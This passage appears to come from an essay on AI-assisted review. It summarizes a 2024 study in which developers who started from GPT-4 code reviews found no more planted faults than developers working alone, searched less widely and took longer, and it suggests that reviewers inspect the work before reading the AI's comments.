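An AI review can also affect what people look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review short programs with planted faults. Some worked alone, while others started from a GPT-4 review they could edit. The developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had reported, but typically found half of the planted faults with or without its help.

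GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who started from them added little. If they had searched as well as those working alone, and their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, they would have found roughly 1 − 0.5 × 0.58 = 71%. That figure is optimistic because people and models often miss the same faults. But the developers who started from GPT-4's reviews also searched less widely, commenting on 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for those working alone. The additional problems in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly minor.

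The experiment had only 24 reviews in each group. Newer models would give developers a better starting list, but that wouldn't necessarily make them search further. People working with CriticGPT likewise caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before reading the AI's comments. At ICLR, the AI likewise commented only on finished reviews. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI less blindly if they had to make an initial decision before seeing its advice. Authors can do this by listing their draft's weaknesses before opening the AI review. This probably won't save time, but developers who started from the AI's list didn't save any either. They took an average of 56 minutes, compared with 42 for those working alone, though the difference could be due to chance.
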